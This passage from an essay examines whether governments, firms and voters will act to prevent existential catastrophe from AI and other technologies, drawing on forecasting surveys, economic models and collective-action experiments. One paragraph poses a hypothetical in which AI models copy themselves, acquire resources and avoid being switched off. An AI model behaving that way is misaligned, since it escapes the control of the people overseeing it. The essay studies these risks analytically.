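Only the last of these is directly about the response. Timing also affects the response, since people with more time have more chances to act. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

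Individual comments show how differently people had counted the response. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a sceptic under the name James who compared humanity to an immune system. If an AI did something bad, people would react, so a bad event alone would not raise his forecast. He also described a "warning paradox": his forecast was low partly because safety researchers gave high ones, and he thought theirs might be high partly because of people like him. James's figure is therefore clearly a forecast that already counts the response, and it relies partly on other people being more worried than he is.

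At least one concerned participant's original estimate was closer to a warning. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six gave policy responses as a reason. One of the three, who moved from 21% to 18%, admitted that the original model hadn't really included regulation. That looks like sleepwalk bias, and correcting it removed three percentage points. Another went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown seem more likely. A reader in early 2023 could reasonably have lowered both original estimates to account for the response, but lowering the revised estimates in the same way would have counted it twice.

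To avoid this confusion, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends *conditional forecasts*, in which people give one probability for a world with a particular response and another for a world without it. The essay suggests that some of the disagreement about AI comes from people silently assuming different responses. The 2023 project allows a partial test, because it asked for the risk on the assumption that certain AI regulation passed by 2030:

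| Median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | If the regulation passes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 18% | 27.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.14% |

If hidden assumptions about regulation explained the disagreement, the two groups' estimates should converge once both groups assume the same thing, but they hardly do. The concerned group's estimate is about 180 times the sceptical group's with regulation and about 200 times without it. One kind of regulation isn't the whole response, so this doesn't rule out the essay's explanation, but it suggests that most of the gap has other causes.

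The difference between 27.8% and 18% also doesn't measure how much risk regulation removes. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants imagined everything that would be true in a world where the event happened. For example, governments might pass strict rules because AI had turned out to be frightening, and that world would look more dangerous even if the rules worked.

### What would change the sceptics' minds

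The project also asked how certain events would change the sceptics' estimates. One was "escalating warning shots", two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The median sceptic gave this about a 0.2% chance, but would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened. If METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

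These updates help show whether the sceptics' 0.1% already counted a good response. Sceptics tended to argue that AI was unlikely to do serious harm by 2030, and that society would respond well to early signs of harm. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that two escalating disasters would prove both claims wrong. The sceptics' estimate would then rise thirteenfold, but it would still be far below the 20% that the concerned group gave without any such disaster. The sceptics' confidence therefore didn't depend only on expecting a good early response.

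The concerned group reacted less predictably. In the more carefully considered version of the question, their median estimate was lower if the warning shots happened (17%) than if they did not (23%). In a version they answered in about ten minutes, it was higher, at 37%. Medians can easily shift with so few people, but warning shots are also ambiguous, because an AI that kills people is evidence of danger and may also frighten governments into acting. Three of the 11 concerned participants said they would be less worried if METR found the dangerous abilities. The reasons people gave included that the tests would evidently be working and that the discovery might prompt a policy response.

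Both studies date from an earlier period of AI, and some of their shorter-range predictions can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed to another likely miss, on the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024. The median superforecaster predicted $35 million and the median expert $65 million, while GPT-4, released in March 2023, seems to have cost around $60 million. A commenter who cited this under Hadshar's article added that predictions of slow progress tend to be proved wrong sooner than predictions of fast progress, so an early comparison will favour the people who expected fast progress.

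Those misses concern the speed of the technology and don't show that either group misjudged governments. But speed is the first of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking. A forecaster who expected AI to advance slowly may also have overestimated how much time people would have to respond, and would then need to lower *q* as well as move the dates earlier.

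## Checking whether governments, firms and voters have reason to act

The sceptics in the 2023 project expected society to respond well to early signs of harm from AI. An obvious reason to expect this is that presidents, generals and chief executives would die with everyone else. A factory owner can profit from polluting a river and live upstream, but nobody would survive extinction to benefit from the money saved by not preventing it.

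People don't need to care about future generations to want protection from extinction. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, makes this case in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He cites a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which even selfish people should spend over 8% of national income each year on reducing the risk from AI. Economists also have reason for optimism because people buy more safety as they get richer.

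### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, imagine a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for safety. Technology improves at a steady rate, which makes people richer but a catastrophe more likely. The planner can reduce the danger by banning risky processes or paying for things like pandemic detection.

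Their *hazard rate* is the probability of an existential catastrophe per year:

hazard rate = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume, *x* is the share of that maximum it actually consumes, and *k* is a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consuming the old amount and spend all the gains on safety, *x* halves, and the hazard rate becomes 2 × ¼ = ½ of what it was. The hazard rate falls in the second case because β is larger than α; if it were not, people could become safer only by consuming less.

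While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the planner spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rate rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

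Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the planner gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. At 1 or below, the hazard rate falls too slowly or stops falling, and a catastrophe eventually happens even though the planner makes no mistakes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that γ is above 1.

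The simulation starts in 1949 and uses a γ of 1.5. In it, today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, the planner doesn't start paying for safety until around 2050, and humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

That leaves a 35% chance of catastrophe under a policy that is optimal by the planner's own standards. Their formula puts only about 3 of those 35 percentage points before the planner starts spending. Nearly all the rest is spread over the centuries afterwards, because the hazard rate eventually takes about 170 years to halve. The planner also discounts the future by 2% a year, so a loss a century away counts about an eighth as much as the same loss today.

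Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast. But it does show that the remaining risk can be large even if richer societies pay for safety.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, that version tied the danger to how much people consume, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend on technology, and its authors believe it survives the objection, but the rate still falls only because the planner acts.

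Spending on reducing existential risk has risen. Three centuries ago, hardly anyone had conceived of humans causing their own extinction, so spending presumably started from nothing. Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and precautions that people take mainly against smaller disasters. The rise so far is weak evidence about whether spending will grow fast enough.

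### How much risk a selfish person would accept

People who want to survive still accept some risk of death when they drive to work or climb mountains. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of advanced AI.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using AI. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should stop immediately.

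As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and at some point they should stop even if the risk is only 1% a year. If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated chance is 4%.

Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

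| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption isn't worth much risk, because wellbeing is already fairly close to its ceiling. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so people who expect AI to cure diseases could reasonably accept a far larger risk.

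Even the smallest figure in the table, 1.9%, is 19 times a remaining risk of 1 in 1,000. A government that shared its citizens' wish to live and weighed the risk exactly as Jones does could still go ahead with something whose danger few people would call negligible.

The people in power may also have less to lose than the average citizen. Jones assumes that people have a 1% chance of dying each year. Suppose a leader cares about nobody else and has a 5% chance, which leaves about 20 more years to live on average. With γ at 2 and the rest of Jones's numbers unchanged, the largest risk worth taking for 10% growth and a halved death rate rises from 29% to 46%. Most leaders care about their children and their country, so few would take that gamble. But that means their restraint depends heavily on those attachments, and less on the fact that they would die too.

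Jones leaves out several things that could make people more cautious, including the options of spending money to make AI safer and waiting until it is safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, but notes that many people would disagree.

### From one planner to many governments

Both models describe what a single planner should choose for everyone, assuming the planner knows how large the risk is and can carry out the decision. Jones explicitly sets aside the question of how anyone could shut AI down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume the best possible policy, and that a bad enough policy could overturn their results. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from the best, even by the standards of people who discount the future at an ordinary rate. The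 models give a standard for judging governments, but they don't predict what governments will do.

Humanity's survival is a *global public good*, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country that receives 2% of the benefit would pay $10 billion to gain $2 billion, so it has no selfish reason to act alone. A country that receives a quarter would gain $25 billion, so it has a selfish reason to pay the full cost if nobody else will.

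Large countries therefore have reason to act, and the argument that others will step in is stronger for cheap precautions than for expensive ones. But the larger country would still reject any precaution whose benefit to the world is less than four times its cost, and the smaller one would reject any whose benefit is less than 50 times its cost. Each would also prefer that someone else paid, which raises the separate problem of getting them to act together.

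Leigh adds that most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. They can't vote, buy insurance or sue for damages, so their interests count only as far as living people care about them. He also says that when a government tightens access to dangerous pathogens, success may mean that nothing dramatic happens, and it's hard to win credit for that when budgets are tight. Even altruistic policymakers, he says, are under strong pressure to work on problems that are immediate, local and visible.

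Leigh analyses the problem as an economist and offers no inside evidence of how cabinets make these decisions. His lecture is itself a small counterexample, since he is a serving minister speaking publicly about a danger that wins few votes. He wants governments to ask how every powerful new technology affects the hazard rate, and he suggests that a country of Australia's size specialise in one area, such as biosecurity or testing AI systems.

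### Dangers that nobody has experienced

People can learn to manage a shared resource after they have damaged it. If everyone takes too many fish, catches fall, and the fishers have a reason to agree on limits. The law professor Jonathan Wiener contrasts this familiar "tragedy of the commons" with dangers so rare and so large that people get no such lesson. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gives three reasons why people neglect them:

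- **The unavailability heuristic.** People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember examples, and nobody remembers a human extinction.
- **Mass numbing.** Concern doesn't grow in step with the number of victims. One trapped child can hold a country's attention in a way that a statistic about millions does not.
- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of punishment is weak when the disaster would also destroy the courts and voters who might do the punishing.

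The public is often more worried than experts about familiar and vivid dangers. But Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. Elected officials then have to act on expert advice before voters demand action, which is much harder than responding to a frightened public.

Wiener considers the inability to learn from experience a better argument for early precautions than uncertainty alone. But he warns that precautions need careful analysis, because people may set the wrong priorities or increase one catastrophic risk while reducing another.

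Voters don't always reward precautions, even against disasters that happen regularly. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) used US data on natural disasters, government spending and elections, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, but a president who moved money from relief to preparedness could lose votes.

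Later evidence is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found more public interest in preparedness than earlier work had suggested. The earlier and later findings could both be right, since people can want preparedness and still not notice which politician paid for it. Legislators typically believe that voters care more about relief, and if they are wrong, they will keep underspending on preparedness until someone corrects them.

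Floods and hurricanes are an imperfect guide to extinction. No government can offer relief after extinction, so voters can't prefer relief to prevention. But a town that floods every ten years can eventually see whether its new flood wall works, while nobody can see whether a precaution against extinction worked, so politicians have even less chance of earning credit for one.

### What a company stands to lose

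The law usually makes companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. This works badly when the harm exceeds what they can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a project that would earn $5 billion but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The company can lose at most $100 billion, so even if a court could collect after the disaster, the expected penalty is only $1 billion, and the project still looks profitable.

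Jones uses a value of about $10 million for an American life. If we value all eight billion lives at that amount, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to $800 trillion of expected harm. No firm could pay for that much harm, and compulsory insurance wouldn't help, because no insurer could pay such a claim either.

The company's staff would die too. At the same $10 million per life, a 1% chance of death costs each employee $100,000, or $500 million for all 5,000, which is a tenth of the project's profit. Their wish to survive gives the company some reason to be careful, but it doesn't account for the harm to other people, which is nearly all of the harm.

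Liability for small accidents can still help prevent large ones. A laboratory that expects to pay for a minor leak may install equipment that also prevents a major one. Liability helps much less when small and large accidents require different precautions, or when a technology causes no small accidents before a disaster. Governments can also require a licence before a company takes the risk, but how well this works depends on whether governments have reason to be strict.

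In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks how a society can supply enough safety to benefit from powerful technology. Companies have good reason to supply safety that their customers want and can check. Air passengers want to survive the flight, a crash is hard to hide, and an airline with a bad record loses business. A customer has much less reason to pay extra for an AI system that is slightly less likely to end the world, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

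AI companies can profit from making systems that do what customers ask. Nielsen argues that this wouldn't be enough, because an entirely obedient but extraordinarily powerful system could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. He thinks the basic problem is how much power the technology gives people, whoever controls it. It isn't obvious who would pay AI companies to protect the rest of the world from their customers.

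### Reasons to create the danger

Governments and companies may not try hard enough to prevent extinction, and they also build dangerous technologies themselves. For example, nuclear-armed states keep arsenals that could cause a global catastrophe because they believe the weapons protect them from attack. This can be sensible for a single government, since its own country gets most of the protection while the whole world shares the danger.

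Leigh describes the same imbalance in AI and biotechnology. He treats the risk of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Adding to dangerous capability brings a company profits or gives a state a strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of adding to defensive capacity goes to rivals and future generations. He therefore expects both companies and states to invest too much in capability and too little in defence. He also warns that a government or company with superhuman AI might gain an advantage too great for normal competition or diplomacy to correct. That prospect should frighten everyone else, but it also gives governments and companies a reason to try to build superhuman AI first.

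Growing richer may not make countries more cautious if they fear their rivals. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of being conquered can make countries spend on war and dangerous technology however much they consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner has no rivals and so never has this reason to accept danger. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft paper by Currie (2026), adds rivals to models of this kind. In its model, competitors stop racing once they are rich enough, provided that racing makes them richer, but they may invest less in safety than a planner would.

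A few people don't want humanity to survive. Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried in the 1980s and 1990s to get weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Such groups are rare and have lacked the means. But Nielsen expects advancing technology to give small groups more destructive power. If he's right, safety will depend more on whether governments can stop such groups and less on what most people want.

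Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, criticise reliance on elites who themselves contribute to the danger. People who argue that others will prevent extinction are usually relying on these same elites. A defence ministry that judges the safety of its own weapons has a reason to find them safe, and so does a company that judges its own AI. Outside inspectors, courts and a free press can correct for this only if they have access to the facts and the power to act on them.

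States have also restrained themselves. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and Washington and Moscow have dismantled most of the nuclear warheads they held during the Cold War. A government that contributes to a danger can therefore still reduce it. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

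Governments can give up a weapon or technology more easily when it adds little to what they already have. A country with nuclear weapons doesn't need germ weapons to deter an attack, and it can scrap thousands of warheads while keeping enough to destroy any enemy. Advanced AI offers profits, military power and perhaps longer lives, so a government that held back would give up much more.

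## Checking whether many actors can act together

Nearly 200 governments, thousands of laboratories and eight billion people would all lose from extinction, so it seems likely that somebody among them would step in. But a larger number of actors can make a response either more or less likely, depending on what it takes to stop the danger. Economists distinguish three types of collective effort:

- One sufficient effort is enough. If a single space agency deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe.
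- Efforts add up. Climate change depends on total emissions, so each country's cuts contribute a little.
- The weakest participant decides. A pathogen can escape from one careless laboratory, however careful all the others are.

The same danger can involve all three. Keeping a pathogen contained depends on the worst laboratory, inventing a vaccine takes one successful team, and vaccinating the world takes contributions from many countries.

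### When one effort is enough

The earlier calculation for five parallel chances assumed that each actor tries just as hard however many others there are. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses what happens if people try less hard because someone else might act.

In his game, any one of *N* actors can stop the danger. Whoever acts loses *K*, and everyone gains *U* if at least one of them acts. *U* is larger than *K*, so acting is worthwhile for anyone who expects the others to do nothing. The actors choose at the same time and can't talk to each other.

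Let *d* be the probability that each actor holds back. Someone who acts gets *U* − *K* for certain. Someone who holds back gets *U* unless the other *N* − 1 actors all hold back too, which has probability *d*^(*N*−1). If acting were clearly better, everyone would act, and each would then prefer to leave it to the rest. If holding back were clearly better, nobody would act, and each would then prefer to step in. The behaviour is stable only when both choices are worth the same:

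*U* − *K* = *U*(1 − *d*^(*N*−1)), so *d* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N*−1))

Nobody acts if all *N* actors hold back, which has probability *d*^*N*:

probability that nobody acts = (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

If acting costs a fifth of what it gains for the person who acts, the results are:

| Number of actors | Chance that a given actor acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
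| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

Each extra actor makes the others less willing to act, and this slightly outweighs the benefit of having another possible rescuer. As a result, the chance that nobody acts rises toward a limit of 20% (*K*/*U*). Diekmann shows that, on average, the actors do no better than if they had always acted.

The limit supports the expectation that someone will step in. If a precaution costs each actor a thousandth of what survival is worth to them, the chance that nobody takes it stays below 1 in 1,000, however many actors there are. But *U* is the benefit as the actors see it. A government that thinks the disaster is only 1% likely will count only 1% of the benefit, which makes *K*/*U* a hundred times larger. If the actors think the precaution costs more than it's worth to them, none will take it.

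The formula also assumes that the actors are all alike, that they know one effort is enough, and that nobody can wait to see what the others do. If these assumptions don't hold, the actors may do much better. The game also has other stable outcomes, in which exactly one actor steps in and everyone is safe. But without some way of coordinating, the actors can't tell which of them should step in.

Assigning the duty in advance solves this problem. If a law makes one agency responsible for deflecting asteroids, the chance that nobody acts is the chance that the agency fails. A second agency with orders to check on the first, and to take over if it fails, would reduce that chance further.

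A natural leader can have the same effect. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) describes three bystanders, only one of whom can swim, watching someone drown. The formula absurdly predicts that the swimmer is the least likely to jump in, though it is common sense that everyone will expect the swimmer to do it.

Diekmann tested this on 328 students in Mannheim, each of whom played one version of the game for money. When acting cost each player half of the benefit, 39% did not act. When acting cost one player a tenth of the benefit and the other player half, 5% of the players with the low cost did not act, compared with 81% of those with the high cost. If we combine these choices as though the students had been paired at random, the chance that neither player acts is 15% in the equal pairs and 4% in the unequal pairs.

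A slight advantage wasn't enough to make one player take the lead in larger groups. In groups of five where acting cost one player 40% of the benefit and the others 50%, 70% of the players with the lower cost held back, compared with 72% of players in groups where everyone had the same cost. So it may help if one country is far better placed than any other to stop a danger, but several roughly equal powers could all wait for someone else to act.

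The students were also more willing to act than the formula predicts. For five equal players, the formula gives a 42% chance that nobody acts, while the students' choices imply 19%. *Let George Do It* points out that it isn't hard to find large groups that have overcome free riding. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) finds that when volunteers share a cost that is low enough and falls rapidly as more people volunteer, a larger group can be more likely to act than a smaller one.

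### Each side expecting the other to act

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe policymakers and people in the AI industry relying on each other in this way. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the AI companies have their systems under control, and regularly meet people in the industry who say regulation will fix the problem. They see Pichai's faith that humanity will rally as an especially bad example because he runs a company that is building the technology.

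In one respect this is worse than the volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann's actors know that the danger remains until somebody stops it, so each of them still acts some of the time. An official who believes that engineers have already solved the problem has no reason to act. Preventing extinction may also require both groups, with engineers working out how to make AI safe and governments preventing the release of unsafe systems. If so, the danger remains when either group leaves the problem to the other, even if the other does its job.

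The evidence for this pattern is anecdotal. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigners reporting their own conversations up to August 2025, and they don't say how many people held each view. They also allow that politicians who want to win the AI race may only have better chatbots in mind. If so, those politicians aren't thinking about extinction, so they aren't relying on engineers to prevent it. Where officials and engineers do rely on each other, the mistake should be fairly easy to correct. Officials can ask companies for evidence that their systems are under control, and engineers can ask which agency has the power to stop an unsafe release.

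### When efforts add up

No single actor can reduce the world's emissions to a safe level. The same is true of some dangers from war. The amount of smoke from a nuclear war would depend on how many cities burned, and so on several countries' arsenals. In such cases, each actor has to decide whether its own contribution will make enough difference.

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups could reach a shared target to avoid a probable loss. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If not, they risked losing all of it. The risk was 90% for ten of the groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

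If the players split the target equally, each would contribute €20 and keep €20. If nobody contributed and the risk was 90%, each would keep only €4 on average. Contributing was better for the group, but only five of the ten groups reached the target. With a 50% risk, both choices were worth €20 on average, and one group reached the target. With a 10% risk, contributing nothing was worth €36 on average, and no group reached it.

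The gamble behind the last result was sensible with only pocket money at stake, but it would be worrying if people treated a 10% risk of extinction the same way. The first result weakens the argument that others will act, because half the groups failed even though they knew the target and the likelihood of the loss, and would all have gained from preventing it.

In most real cases, nobody knows the target either. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, who study international cooperation, tested how much this matters. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes their design. Groups of ten people bought poker chips that stood for emission cuts. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell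 below a threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

Ten groups played each version:

| Number of chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | 40% |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | 0% |

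The prices explain why cooperation collapsed. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine players buy 135 chips, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip raises the chance of safety by only about one percentage point. That is worth about 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. The total is more than a cheap chip costs but less than an expensive one, so a selfish player buys all ten cheap chips and none of the expensive ones. The group then has only 100 chips and is almost certain to lose, even though each expensive chip would have been worth €2 to the ten players together.

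A narrower range makes each chip more likely to be decisive. When the range is 20 chips wide, an expensive chip is worth €0.80 to the buyer, still less than it costs. When the range is 10 chips wide, it's worth €1.55. This fits the results, since only the groups with the narrowest range had any success against an uncertain threshold.

*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains the change in terms of two kinds of game. When the threshold is known, each actor benefits from contributing if enough others do. This is a *coordination game*, in which the actors mainly need confidence that the others will contribute. An uncertain threshold turns it into a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each actor does better by contributing less, whatever the others do, even though they all end up worse off when everyone does this.

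Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether an early warning could restore cooperation. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Each group had to contribute enough to reach a threshold, either $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240, or lose 90% of its remaining money. Halfway through, some groups with the random threshold unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The less precise warning didn't help. The more precise one increased cooperation, and fewer groups suffered the loss, but that reduction was not statistically reliable.

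Communication can help when the players know the target. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the computer made three players contribute heavily in the first three rounds and the other three contribute nothing. If the players couldn't communicate, those who had kept their money went on contributing much less than the others. If they could make pledges, even non-binding ones, groups were much more likely to avoid disaster, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference.

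Promises help less when players have no good reason to keep them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a later game that exposed players whose contributions were too small. The players made more ambitious pledges but mostly didn't keep them, and the public criticism hardly reduced the chance of catastrophe. Barrett says countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute."

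### From students to states

These experiments are all small. Each version had ten groups, so a 40% success rate means that four groups succeeded. All 30 groups facing the three wider ranges failed, which is stronger evidence, but the players were still strangers in a laboratory.

Barrett (2015), in *Avoiding dangerous climate change is possible*, lists some differences between these groups and states. The real climate game has 192 countries instead of six players, and a catastrophe would cost people far more than €40 each. He also notes that assuming a known and avoidable threshold makes cooperation considerably easier. More players make agreement harder, but higher stakes give countries more reason to try.

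Unlike the students in these games, states can also negotiate for years, inspect one another's facilities and punish a country that breaks its promise. But their leaders answer to voters and may leave office before the harm occurs. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which conditions make cooperation hard than about how often governments will fail to cooperate.

In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016), the economist Scott Barrett uses game theory to work out when countries succeed in acting together. He identifies conditions in which rational countries would guarantee a catastrophe even though they would all be better off avoiding it. Uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe is critical, while other conditions that seem important may make no difference. He applies the analysis mainly to climate change, but also to the millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear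 arms control.

Asking whether governments know where the danger begins is more useful than asking whether they can cooperate in general. If they know, they may only need to trust one another to stay on the safe side. Otherwise, they need an agreement that gives each country another reason to contribute.

Trade can provide that reason, as it did in the ozone treaty. Suppose that joining an agreement costs a country $8 billion more than it gets back in safety. Members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each member's refusal costs an outsider $200 million. Staying out then costs the country $4 billion if there are 20 members and $10 billion if there are 50, so it joins only in the second case. The difficult part is getting past 40 members. After that, the rest join out of self-interest, provided that members really do refuse to trade with outsiders.

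This works less well if the country staying out is so large that others can't afford to stop trading with it. It may not work at all if staying out offers a decisive military advantage. For some dangers, even an agreement that covers almost everyone is not enough.

### When the weakest participant decides

Imagine that 100 laboratories could each carry out an experiment that would be disastrous for everyone. Each has a 1% chance of going ahead, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.99^100, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one goes ahead. To lower that to 1%, each laboratory's chance would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

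*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone wants what is best for the world. Suppose 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide it's too dangerous, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead. The most optimistic country has made the decision for everybody, and the most optimistic judgement is usually too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

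In one model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. If the project's harm equals the typical size of these errors, a single actor wrongly approves it about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50%, even though none of them is selfish or biased.

The 63% figure depends on the laboratories deciding independently. If they all had the same evidence and made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them went ahead could be as low as 1%. Sharing information can therefore help, but discussion won't always produce agreement, and some information is dangerous to share. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors who disagree should defer to laws or existing institutions, or vote and follow the majority.

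The voting rule makes a large difference. Suppose five governments can each start a project, and each independently misjudges it 10% of the time, whether it's harmful or beneficial:

| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 41% | 99.999% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

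Requiring everyone's approval gives the best protection against a harmful project, but it also blocks many useful ones, and a safety agreement can be one of these. If each of the five governments can veto the agreement, one misjudgement can prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues give the permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example of actors who can each block a decision. Requiring unanimous consent to prevent a risk therefore has the opposite effect from requiring it to take one.

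*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle of deferring to the group. Much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries, and whistleblowers have to defy their colleagues, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They add that earlier societies may have been too deferential, in which case more unilateral action would have helped.

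The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea. It is much weaker when the harm could be permanent, because a record of mostly beneficial risks includes only mistakes that humanity survived. For example, in 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, but the country survived.

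Majority votes also work only if people obey them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that with perfect coordination, people wouldn't strictly need to solve the technical problem of controlling superhuman AI, because they could avoid all experiments that carried a real risk of creating an uncontrolled one. But he writes that humanity "is not a single mind but billions of them", and companies and countries are racing for their own reasons.

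### How much power would be enough?

Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or at least manageable, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear explosive from common materials.

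If one in a million of the world's eight billion people tried to use such a weapon, there would be 8,000 attempts. To keep the chance that any of them succeeded below 1%, the police could fail to stop only about 1 attempt in 800,000, and even excellent ordinary policing isn't that reliable.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that almost any action has somebody willing to take it. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so his hypothesis covers global catastrophes as well as extinction.

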